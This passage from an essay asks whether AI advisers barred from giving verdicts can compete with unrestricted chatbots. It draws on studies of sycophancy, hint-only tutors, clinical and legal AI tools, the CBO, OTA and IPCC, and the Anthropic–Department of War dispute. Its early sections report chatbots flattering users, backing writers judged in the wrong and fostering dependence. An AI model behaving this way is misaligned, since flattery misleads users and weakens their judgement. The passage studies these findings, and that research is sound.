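A restricted adviser also has to compete with rivals that can give verdicts, and so can tell users they are right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When readers of a Reddit forum had judged a post's writer to be in the wrong, the models still took the writer's side 51% of the time.

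The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either supported or criticised their actions. According to the paper's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), people rated the supportive chatbot's responses 9% higher in quality, trusted it 8% to 9% more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. The supportive chatbot also left people more convinced that they had been right and less willing to make amends. Participants called it "objective" and "fair" about as often as they did the critical one, so many apparently did not distrust it for flattering them.

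These results are weaker evidence about restricted advisers than they seem. The researchers had instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so the 13% gap is between approval and condemnation, and an adviser that gives no verdict would offer neither.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) offers a better comparison because it included a neutral chatbot that set out several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, much as an adviser limited to facts and arguments might. In one experiment, 500 people had short conversations with the neutral chatbot, a flattering one and a challenging one, in random order and without labels, and then chose the one they would most want to keep talking to. The flattering chatbot received 54.6% of the choices, well above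 the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

Of these experiments, this one is closest to the assembly member's choice between two advisers, and its result is less one-sided than the selection model's worst case. More than 45% of people preferred a chatbot that did not flatter them, even after trying one that did. If they kept that preference, they would resemble the model's users who never switch. But some of them chose the challenging chatbot, which argued with them, and an adviser that gives only figures would not satisfy that preference either.

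In another of the experiments, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either the flattering or the neutral chatbot. They rated the two about equally for practical advice and new perspectives, but rated the flattering one higher for emotional support, recognition and certainty. At least in personal matters, the neutral adviser's disadvantage seems to come more from how it makes people feel than from the information it gives. In a three-week study of 1,364 people, some of whom had no AI at all, users of the flattering chatbot felt more understood than users of the neutral one, and the difference grew over time. But the researchers assigned the chatbots, so participants couldn't show a preference by switching.

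Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that people do not always prefer a chatbot that agrees with them more. Their 1,500 participants made decisions such as how to invest or how much money to give away. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. People found a second version, which flattered and agreed even more, less useful and less enjoyable. They were also less willing to use it again in a choice with an incentive attached, though the evidence for this last effect is weak.

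The disagreement with Ibrahim and colleagues may be smaller than it looks. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a flattering chatbot with a very flattering one, and they suggest that existing models may already give people about as much validation as they want. Their participants were also making decisions in a task, where useful advice might matter more than in a conversation about a family quarrel. The result shows that an unrestricted adviser can lose users by agreeing too much, but not that those users would switch to an adviser that never agrees with anyone.

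### When people notice the flattery

Flattery can drive people away if it is obvious enough. Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, had 100 people answer three factual questions, such as the month Napoleon died. Everyone had to consult a chatbot on the first question but could choose whether to use it on the other two. Of the 50 people given standard ChatGPT, 47 used it and followed its answers throughout, compared with 29 of the 50 whose chatbot simply agreed with their guesses.

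This experiment measured what people did. In the half of the flattered group that never learned the correct answers, 16 people followed the chatbot on all three questions, yet 15 of them reported that its responses were neither reliable nor accurate. People can evidently keep using an adviser they distrust. However, their only alternative was their own knowledge, and they might have left if Carro had offered a second chatbot. The flattery was also much cruder than most people would encounter in practice, and Carro excluded 41% of the original participants, partly because the chatbot sometimes failed to flatter them.

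Outside the laboratory, people can use more than one chatbot. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) covers about 3,600 posts and 140,000 comments from a ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Some users found that ChatGPT was flattering them when they gave the same prompt to Claude or Gemini, and others when they proposed a deliberately bad idea. Several wrote that they no longer trusted its answers. But some people who were isolated, or coping with trauma or mental illness, sought out the affirmation. People who write on such a forum are unlikely to be typical, so the posts don't show how common either reaction is.

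Access to several advisers could sometimes help the restricted one. A member who asks the AI on her phone to argue for counting future deaths the same as present ones, and then to argue for discounting them, may get equally enthusiastic answers. She might then find the official adviser's bare figures more attractive.

Many people never run such a test, and they may leave an adviser that does not confirm their views even when it helps them. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to work out a hidden rule from sequences of numbers that a chatbot showed them. The first sequence was 2-4-6, and the rule was that all three numbers were even. When the chatbot picked sequences that fitted the person's current guess, 8.4% of people discovered the rule, compared with 29.5% when it showed random sequences of even numbers.

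Yet in groups of roughly 110, 16.1% of the people who saw the random sequences (about 18) gave no final rating of their confidence, compared with 1.8% (about 2) of those whose guesses the chatbot kept confirming. The chatbot that showed random sequences taught people the most and also lost the most people. The experiment was not designed to measure departures, and a missing rating at the end of a five-minute task is a minor one, but these people did leave rather than only report that they might.

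### Approval in real conversations

The evidence closest to moral advice comes from users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to search 1.5 million conversations for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation might lead the user to believe something false, adopt a value judgement that was not really their own or act against their values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In the conversations flagged for value judgements, users almost always asked for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong" and "who is right", and rarely disputed the one they got.

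A rule against verdicts would withhold what these users were asking for. The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of potential harm, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

The approval did not always last. The share of thumbs-up was well below average in conversations with signs that users had in fact adopted a value judgement that was not their own, or had acted against their own values. These signs often included regret, such as when someone sent a message Claude had drafted and then complained that it did not sound like them. The share was still above average when users had apparently come to believe something false, presumably because they had not noticed.

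Regret could in principle bring people back to a restricted adviser, but it comes late and only to those who recognise the harm. A member may approve of her phone's verdict tonight and regret her vote a year later without connecting the two. The ratings also come only from users who chose to give them and apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated Claude if it had declined to give a verdict. The ratings are evidence that people often like such conversations, but not that they would leave an adviser that refused to have them.

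### Ratings, intentions and actual switching

None of these studies tracked people moving from a restricted adviser to an unrestricted one over time. The table lists what each study measured and the alternatives available to its participants.

| Study | What it measured | Alternative available |
|---|---|---|
| Nahar and colleagues | Ratings, including one item on intention to use | None |
| Zheng and colleagues | Ratings and stated willingness to use again | None |
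| Pasch | Votes between two answers | A second model's answer |
| Kireyev | Whether the user sent another message | Any, but unrecorded |
| Cheng and colleagues | Ratings and stated intention to return | None |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Choice of which chatbot to continue with | Two other chatbots |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ratings and an incentivised choice to use again | Not using that chatbot |
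| Carro | Whether people kept using and following the chatbot | Their own knowledge |
| Noshin and colleagues | Users' own accounts | Other chatbots |
| Batista and Griffiths | Learning and confidence, with departures as a by-product | Leaving the task |
| Sharma and colleagues | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down | Any, but unrecorded |

The penalty for withholding an answer seems largest when people judge single answers, as in Chatbot Arena votes. It seems smaller, and sometimes disappears, when they judge a whole system or decide whether to send another message. One reason may be that switching advisers takes more effort than rating an answer, though switching would take very little effort in the assembly.

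### Tutors that give hints

School tutoring is a closer parallel, because a tutor that gives only hints can run on the same model as one that gives answers. In a trial published in 2024 as *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school practise mathematics with an open version of GPT-4, a guarded version meant to give hints without revealing the solution, or their usual materials. During practice, students with the open version scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the guarded version scored 127% higher. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the open version scored 17% lower than those who had practised without it, while students who had used the guarded version scored about the same as those who had practised without it.

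This adviser is useful but narrow, and its users' marks didn't suffer during practice. The restriction doesn't fully explain that result, because the researchers also gave the guarded version correct solutions and advice from teachers, which the open version lacked. The result does show that a system can withhold the answer and still be more useful than one that gives it, at least when its designers know the material well. But nobody could give an adviser the correct solution for how to discount future deaths.

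The trial does not show which tutor students would have picked, because the researchers assigned the versions and a student who tired of hints could not switch to the open one during a session. Many students with the open version asked it for the answer, which suggests that at least some of those with the guarded version would have done the same if they could.

Optional study modes let students decide whether to use an adviser that withholds answers. OpenAI added one to ChatGPT in July 2025. It responds with questions and hints, and students who want the answer can turn it off mid-conversation. The most informative figure would be the share of students who turn it on and keep it on the night before an assignment is due. OpenAI could measure this, but it has little commercial reason to publish a low number. Even a high number would need careful interpretation, because students who choose a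 study mode presumably want to learn the material, while those who only want to hand something in may never open it.

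## What keeps organisations using an adviser that gives no verdicts?

A student can turn off study mode the night before a deadline. An employee often has less freedom, because the employer decides which tools to provide and holds someone responsible for the work. Organisations might therefore keep a restricted adviser that their members would drop if they could choose.

The most recent evidence comes from AI tools in medicine, law and government, but most of these tools make recommendations. Their restrictions apply to the sources they draw on or to where the user's data goes. A few human institutions do decline to give verdicts, and some have lasted for decades, though their only rivals have been human.

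### Doctors and assistants tied to the literature

OpenEvidence, a chatbot for clinicians, searches medical journals and guidelines and bases its answers on what it finds, with citations. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that the chatbot's monthly active users in the United States rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. According to *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language summary of the same research, 90% of users return from one month to the next. At that rate, only 28% of a starting group would remain after a year if nobody who left came back, though presumably many do. Three of the study's authors work for the company.

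High use doesn't show that doctors prefer OpenEvidence to a general chatbot, because they can use both. In a survey of physicians covered in EMARKETER's *ChatGPT tops physicians’ AI tools, raising pharma visibility stakes*, 83% used ChatGPT, 50% Gemini and 36% OpenEvidence. Other surveys reverse the order. In one survey of 54 hospital clinicians, 52% used OpenEvidence and 7% ChatGPT. The results may differ partly because of what counts as use. EMARKETER notes that the 83% could include versions of ChatGPT made for clinicians, and a doctor who uses a chatbot only to draft letters may count as a user too. The American Medical Association (AMA) found in its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* that over 80% of physicians used AI professionally, but only about 40% used it to summarise research and standards of care, the work OpenEvidence mainly competes for.

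A randomised trial comes closer to testing a direct choice. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, asked 101 American doctors to write management plans for six cases each, based on real requests from general physicians to specialists. For two of the cases, the doctors could use any resource. OpenEvidence announced in a press release that doctors had used its product in 22.3% of these responses, compared with 19.8% for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and all other outside AI tools combined. With 202 responses, that is about 45 against 40. The lead is too small to mean much, but doctors used the literature-bound tool about as often as the other outside AI tools combined when all were equally available.

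The trial also suggests that many professionals don't readily use an unrestricted adviser even when they are given one. The researchers gave the 101 doctors a chat interface to GPT-5.4, then the strongest model in their tests, but only 72 appear to have sent it any messages. Those who did often left its good recommendations out of their plans.

Doctors may stay with OpenEvidence partly because its reliance on the literature reduces its accuracy little, if at all. In the same paper, Wu and colleagues tested AI systems on 100 cases and 1,000 variants of them, and scored each answer against specialists' ratings of what a doctor should and shouldn't do. Four clinical tools that retrieve medical sources made fewer potentially severe errors than the general models. Most of the severe errors across all the systems were omissions. When the researchers added a prompt asking for complete answers, the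 general models improved and the clinical tools got worse, probably because their makers had already tuned them for such questions. The clinical tools' advantage may therefore come as much from tuning as from the restriction on sources.

Other comparisons have had conflicting results about which kind of tool is better. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, had 149 doctors compare unlabelled pairs of answers from OpenEvidence and three general models. OpenEvidence's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 25 percentage points on accuracy and by 39 on the quality of its sources. But the company behind OpenEvidence ran the survey, drew the questions from its own users, and invited 12,000 doctors, of whom about 1% finished. The accuracy lead was smaller, at 14 points, on questions from a public benchmark.

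Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone had reached the opposite result a few weeks earlier. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and accused the researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest, but Oermann stood by the study (Spichak, 2026, *Generalist Versus Specialist*). Feng and colleagues point out that the study's 100 real clinical questions came from a hospital's ChatGPT system. *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care* also found that doctors who didn't know which system had written an answer rated ChatGPT-5 Thinking above OpenEvidence.

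So OpenEvidence did better on questions doctors had asked it, and general models did better on questions doctors had asked ChatGPT. This may be because doctors ask each tool different kinds of question, a possibility Feng and colleagues raise. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs an AI programme and is one of Wu's co-authors, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case.

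If many doctors divide their questions as Rodman does, a restricted adviser could still be used heavily but no longer receive the questions that call for judgement. That would be a poor result for the assembly, because its central question calls for judgement.

OpenEvidence also suggests treatments, which the official adviser may not do. About a third of its users' questions concern treatment. Its record is therefore encouraging for a rule requiring an adviser to support its claims with sources people can check, but it gives little reason to think that doctors would keep using a tool that listed the trials without recommending a drug.

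### Lawyers, and staff who bring their own chatbot

Lawyers have a similar choice. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel search legal databases and cite what they find, while a general chatbot may cite a case that does not exist. Lawyers have an unusually strong reason to prefer checkable sources, but ChatGPT still led the American Bar Association's 2024 technology survey. About 52% were using or seriously considering it, compared with about a quarter for each of the two specialised products. These figures are old for such a fast-moving market.

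In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Courts have since dealt with hundreds of similar filings. A lawyer who signs a brief is responsible for its contents. This gives her a good reason to check the citations, but evidently it doesn't reliably stop her from using a tool that can invent them.

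The specialised tools were also less safe than their marketing implied. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford found that several of them gave false or wrongly sourced answers 17% to 33% of the time, compared with 43% for GPT-4. A lawyer had to check the answers either way, which weakened the argument for paying for the restricted product.

An employer can ban other AI tools, but many employees ignore such rules. In a 2024 survey of 31,000 people by Microsoft and LinkedIn, 78% of those who used AI at work brought their own tools. Microsoft sells AI tools that employers can approve instead, so it had an interest in a high number. In 2025, Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Almost half of the employees who used AI admitted using it in ways that broke their organisation's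 policy, and more than half had presented its output as their own work.

Neither survey separates out employers that provide a restricted tool and forbid the others, which is the case that matters most here. Some people brought their own chatbot because they had no approved one. People also under-report what they hide. Still, the surveys suggest that a rule against phones probably wouldn't stop most leakage in the assembly, particularly since a member who consults a chatbot on her phone in the evening leaves no trace on any official system.

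### Redbox and NIPRGPT

Two governments built chatbots because staff could not safely put official material into commercial ones. The UK's was Redbox. *Redbox*, a transparency record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, says that the Cabinet Office had banned ChatGPT and that officials had no language model they could use with sensitive documents. Redbox gave them access to commercial models inside a secure system, and more than 6,000 people used it. Its team retired it in December 2025, once Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini were widely available in government.

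The US Air Force's NIPRGPT had far more users and closed in the same month. It opened in June 2024 and reached 80,000 people in three months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*. It had reached 700,000 by the time it closed. The Air Force had always called NIPRGPT an experimental bridge, so its closure was expected, but DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31* reports that the Air Force had planned to keep it running into 2026. On 9 December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, which offers commercial models to its whole workforce, and NIPRGPT users had three weeks to move their work.

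Redbox and NIPRGPT restricted where data went but not the content of the model's answers, so their closures do not show that restricted advisers lose to unrestricted ones. The restriction on data remained after they closed, because the government admitted commercial products only on terms that met its security requirements. Once commercial products could meet those requirements, the two tools were no longer needed.

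An assembly could use this by writing "no verdicts" into its rules for any approved adviser, rather than tying the restriction to one product. A better model could then replace the official one without ending the restriction. But while a commercial supplier loses nothing by storing data securely, leaving out verdicts removes something its customers want. The supplier would probably comply for the assembly's official account and keep selling the full version to the members.

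The Department for Business and Trade developed its own offshoot of Redbox, which survived by becoming narrower. In *From Redbox to DBT Assist*, Dennen and Chernbumroong (2026) describe how their team turned it from a general chat into a set of tools for particular jobs. One of these, the Submissions Checker, looks for unclear arguments and weak evidence in the advice officials send to ministers. A policy adviser valued it as "an independent pair of eyes". It resembles an adviser that may only ask questions, because it tests the official's case but doesn't make the case for her.

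This fits Drexler's view that a narrow tool can compete if its narrowness is useful. But Dennen and Chernbumroong run the product and give no usage figures, and other narrow tools did not last. The pilots that the UK government closed along with Redbox included a chatbot for Citizens Advice advisers and a support tool for pharmacists, according to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul*.

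### The Congressional Budget Office

The longest-running adviser of this kind is probably the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which has estimated the cost of bills for the US Congress since 1975 and makes no policy recommendations. The 1974 statute that created it does not forbid recommendations, but Philip Joyce's history *The Congressional Budget Office* (2011) recounts that the office's first director, Alice Rivlin, decided it would make none. The CBO publishes long volumes of options for reducing the deficit, with the arguments for and against each.

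Members of Congress have always had advisers who give verdicts, including party leaders, lobbyists, think tanks and their own staff. They still use CBO, partly because the law directs it to estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a committee approves. These estimates can affect a bill's chances without any recommendation from CBO, because under budget rules a bill that exceeds its limits can face an objection that takes 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome.

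Each party also needs budget estimates that the other will accept. The leaders of the two chambers jointly appoint the director of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), and each party expects to be in the minority at some point, when a neutral estimate is one of the few tools it has. In 1995, a Republican Congress fighting with President Clinton over the deficit made him agree to balance the budget using CBO's figures rather than the White House's.

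The US Congressional Budget Office has survived serious anger from lawmakers. In 2017 it estimated that a Republican health bill would leave 24 million more people uninsured within a decade. Some House Republicans then proposed abolishing the division that writes its cost estimates, along with the division's 89 jobs. The Republican-controlled House rejected the proposal by 309 votes to 116.

But politicians can also get round CBO while leaving it intact. In 2025 it estimated that a large Republican tax and spending bill would add about $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years, compared with existing law. The chair of the Senate Budget Committee used his authority to choose a different baseline, which assumed that expiring tax cuts would continue anyway. Against that baseline, the bill appeared to reduce deficits slightly. CBO calculated both figures correctly. The majority in an assembly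 could similarly instruct the official adviser to assume a discount rate of 3% in every answer, without breaking the rule against verdicts.

### Why the Office of Technology Assessment closed

Congress had set up another analytical body, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), two years before CBO. OTA studied subjects such as missile defence, acid rain and genetic testing. Its reports set out the policy options and their likely effects but did not recommend one. Its board had six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties. Congress stopped funding OTA in 1995, after it had produced about 750 reports.

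Bruce Bimber's *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) argues that OTA became neutral because it served committees and parties that disagreed with each other, and would have lost some of them as clients if it had openly taken sides. Its neutrality helped it gain respect but did not win it strong defenders. The new Republican majority had promised to cut Congress's own spending, and closing an office with a budget of about $20 million was an easy place to start.

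Congress could also close OTA without interrupting legislation, because no bill had to wait for one of its reports. The reports often took more than a year to write and could arrive after the committee had moved on. If Congress had closed CBO, the two parties would have had to agree on a replacement to supply the numbers that Congress's own rules required.

Congress closed one body and relied heavily on the other in the same year, but these are only two cases, and they differed in other ways. Some Republicans thought OTA was biased, partly because of its sceptical reports on Reagan's missile defence programme, and its defenders could not easily rebut the complaint that other agencies did similar work. The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology also shows that an adviser can survive without being a required step in legislation. It has briefed members of parliament without making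 recommendations since 1989, and, as with OTA, no bill has to wait for its work. Its short briefings are cheap, and it has never faced a majority as determined to find savings as the one that closed OTA.

OTA's example suggests that a good reputation may not be enough to keep the assembly using its official adviser. Members could all agree that the adviser was accurate and fair, and still drop it when money was short or its answers were inconvenient.

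### The IPCC and clients who disagree

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, assesses climate research for nearly 200 governments. It describes its work as policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive. Its reports may state how fast emissions would have to fall to limit warming to 1.5°C, but not that governments should choose that limit.

Scientists write the IPCC's reports, but government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line, which lets them enforce the restriction on recommendations. Oil exporters, low-lying islands and large emitters want different policies, so almost any recommendation would offend some delegates, who can hold up the text. Line-by-line approval also makes the summary harder for governments to disown. When governments negotiated the Paris Agreement in 2015, they asked the IPCC for a report on 1.5°C of warming, and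 they later made its assessments one of the inputs to the agreement's five-yearly review of progress.

The drawback is that clients can remove facts as well as verdicts. In 2014 delegates deleted a summary's figures on emissions by national income group, because the grouping might have influenced negotiations over which countries should cut the most. The underlying report kept the data, but far fewer people read it. If each faction in an assembly could veto any line of the official adviser's answer, the adviser might end up strictly neutral but not very informative.

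Scientists might still steer governments despite the approval process. Silke Beck and Martin Mahony argued in 2017 that the IPCC, through the scenarios it assessed, had helped to make a contested policy look normal: removing huge amounts of carbon dioxide from the air later in the century. Many of the scenarios that met the temperature targets relied on it. The IPCC did not tell governments to plan for this, but a reader who saw it in so many scenarios might well conclude that any serious plan included it.

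The clients can also leave. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States would withdraw from the IPCC. The panel can continue without one member, even its largest funder, but it is less useful as a shared source if a major party to the dispute no longer accepts it.

### What would hold a restriction in place

These cases suggest that the pressures that keep an adviser in use differ from those that keep it influential. A required step in a procedure mostly protects use. The assembly could refuse to vote on any motion until the official adviser had stated the motion's effects, so that every member would at least see the figures. To protect the adviser's influence as well, the assembly would have to attach a consequence to those figures, as the Senate's budget rules do. For example, it might require a larger majority for any motion whose estimated cost to future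 people exceeded some limit. The members would then have to set the limit themselves, which would mean answering much of the moral question they had met to settle.

Disagreement among clients mostly protects an adviser's rule against giving verdicts. If half the assembly favours discounting future deaths and half opposes it, each side has reason to fear an official adviser that takes sides. This protection weakens once one side can predict the verdict. Suppose members consult AI models on their phones, and nearly all the capable ones give the answer that future deaths should count in full. Members who agree will want the official adviser to be free to say so, and if they have a majority, they can change the rules. The Congressional Budget Office has been less exposed to this problem because each party can expect some of its estimates to help and others to hurt.

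Liability and professional duty fall on the person who signs. In the AMA's survey, 88% of physicians called proof of safety and effectiveness important for adopting AI, and 86% said the same of assurances about data privacy. Dennen and Chernbumroong make a similar point about officials, who put their own names to a submission even if AI wrote the summary in it. People in that position want to see where a claim came from, and their suppliers may also have a legal reason to show them, since US law exempts some clinical software from regulation as a medical device if a clinician can review the basis of its recommendations.

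These pressures favour answers that a professional can check, but they don't favour withholding the conclusion, and they could eventually put restricted advisers at a disadvantage. Wu and colleagues found that doctors with AI assistance wrote better plans than doctors without it, but still scored below many AI systems working alone. If that gap lasts, a patient's lawyer may ask why a doctor did not consult the system, or why she overruled it. A hospital worried about such claims would want its doctors to have the most capable adviser available and to see its verdicts.

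Members of a moral assembly have no comparable liability. Nobody can sue them for weighing future deaths wrongly, and people living 500 years from now can't have them disciplined. They may feel responsible for the outcome and want to be able to defend their reasons, but an unrestricted adviser will supply reasons. Procedure and mutual distrust therefore apply to the assembly much better than liability does.

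### What human rivals could not do

No rival has ever been much better than CBO at CBO's job. In its periodic reviews, CBO has found its economic forecasts roughly as accurate as those of the White House and private forecasters. If a think tank had begun to predict deficits with half the error, members of both parties would have noticed, and CBO would have had to improve or lose its standing. OTA closed because it lost its funding, not because a stronger rival replaced it. The history of human advisers therefore provides almost no test of what happens to a restricted adviser when an unrestricted one becomes far more capable.

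An official adviser running on the same model as an unrestricted rival could match the rival's facts but not its arguments. Even the best human lobbyist could talk to only a few members at a time, and charged for it. An unrestricted AI can give each of the assembly's 100 members a tailored case on the same evening, at almost no cost.

An AI adviser's restrictions would also be easier to loosen than CBO's. To start recommending policies, CBO would have to persuade several hundred analysts to abandon a rule that has shaped their careers, and both parties would see the change in its published reports. The operator of an AI adviser could change one line of its instructions, perhaps for only some members. Publishing the instructions would help, provided someone outside the operator's control could confirm that the published version was the one in use.

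The most important difference may be how impartial rival advisers appear to the people they advise. CBO stands out because nearly everyone else who offers members of Congress an opinion on a bill has an obvious interest in it, as a lobbyist or a party's economist does. But many people seem to regard a chatbot as impartial even when it argues for a conclusion, as the work on AI-conformity suggested. If members on both sides trusted the same unrestricted adviser, they would already have a shared source, and unlike a restricted adviser, it would answer the question they had asked.

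Members might not trust the same chatbot, or the same chatbot might give them different answers. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, so a member who favours discounting and a member who opposes it could each come to the debate with a confident verdict from a supposedly neutral machine. Once they compared verdicts, they would be in much the same position as two parties with rival budget forecasts, and they would have a reason to want figures that came from neither member's chatbot.

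## Would states accept a restricted adviser if rivals might not?

Unlike rival parties in a legislature, rival governments have no shared budget to agree on, and each gets its advice in private. A government that restricts its AI adviser therefore has to consider that a rival may be getting fuller advice.

### The strategic argument

Suppose two hostile governments each choose between a restricted and an unrestricted adviser for their leaders. If unrestricted advice helps one outmanoeuvre the other, a government that restricts only itself will be at a disadvantage, and it can't check which kind of advice the other's leaders get. Both governments might therefore drop the restriction, even if they would prefer a world in which leaders think for themselves.

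The pressure to drop it depends on the stakes. Say a government values its leaders' independent judgement at v. It loses L if it is restricted and its rival is not, and it gains G if it alone is unrestricted. If p is the probability that the rival is unrestricted, the government should keep its restriction only when

v > pL + (1 − p)G.

With v = 2, L = 10 and G = 1, the government should keep the restriction only if it thinks the chance that its rival is unrestricted is below one in nine, so a fairly small suspicion is enough reason to drop it. If G is 3 instead, the government does better without the restriction even when it is sure the rival has kept its own, so no reassurance will help. If L is only 1 and G is 0.5, it should keep the restriction whatever the rival does.

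War raises L more than anything else. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the US Department of Defense, reasons in much this way. Its January strategy treats military AI as a race that the faster side wins, and accepts "imperfect alignment" as a smaller risk than delay. It also makes delivering new models within 30 days of their public release a main criterion for choosing suppliers.

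An output restriction would handicap some military tasks more than others. Officers with ten minutes to judge a missile warning may have time to read only the probability that it is false, which an adviser limited to figures could give them. The restriction would be a greater handicap in a crisis lasting several days, because the rival's staff could ask their unrestricted adviser for complete plans, likely replies and draft messages. In trade talks, the restricted adviser could estimate the highest tariff the other side would accept. An unrestricted one could also rehearse the talks and write the arguments most likely to move a particular minister, and Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest it would do this well.

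The argument depends on unrestricted advice being better, which is doubtful in some of these cases. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had language models play the leaders of nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of them. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*, Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who now directs a robotics centre, argues that language models make too many mistakes for governments to let them guide weapons. A leader would be better off with bare figures than with an adviser who flatters him into a war he can't win, but governments act on the losses they fear even when those fears are mistaken.

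The argument is weak for the assembly's question. No country gains a lead by deciding first how much a death 500 years from now should count, and a year's delay does it almost no harm. Rivalry could still matter once acting on the answer requires money. If the assembly gives future deaths full weight and recommends moving a tenth of the defence budget into preventing pandemics, the defence ministry will ask what other countries are spending. Governments might also compete to spread their values, and then each would want the most persuasive advocate available.

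Ord's version of the long reflection largely avoids these problems because he assumes it begins only after humanity has secured its future. Christiano's worry about rivalry would apply to a reflection that began sooner.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

The clearest recent conflict between a state and a supplier over the supplier's restrictions is the dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic, the developer of Claude. The dispute is useful evidence of how a state treats a limit that a supplier sets, although it concerned what the military could use Claude for, not whether Claude should give shorter answers or leave out verdicts.

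The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the dispute began. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every AI contract within 180 days.

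Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that the department had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would either label the company a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

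Anthropic refused on 26 February. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, argued that current AI is too unreliable to run fully autonomous weapons. He also argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He pointed out that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, since Hegseth was treating Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

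The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the military up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The department reached a replacement deal with OpenAI the same day. Many consumers sided with Anthropic. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic in early March, under two laws. On 4 March, with the designation already signed, one of his under secretaries emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on contract language.

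Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. By 1 May, while the cases were pending, seven other companies had agreed to supply the department's classified networks, according to the Miami Herald's *Pentagon reaches agreements with leading AI companies*.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it in public, had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand, and had misused a law that Congress wrote to stop adversaries from sabotaging military systems. She struck down the government-wide ban, the order to contractors and one designation. The ruling did not bring the military back as a customer. Two weeks later, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Defense Department had almost finished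 replacing Claude in its classified work.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority held that the department had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's views on regulation. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had overturned three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

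### What the state objected to

The OpenAI deal suggests that states do not reject every restriction a supplier sets. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists the same two prohibitions and adds a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI runs the models on its own cloud service, with safety software that it controls and can update. Anthropic had much less technical control. It could not see the military's prompts or change a model once the military had deployed it, so its limits existed only in writing.

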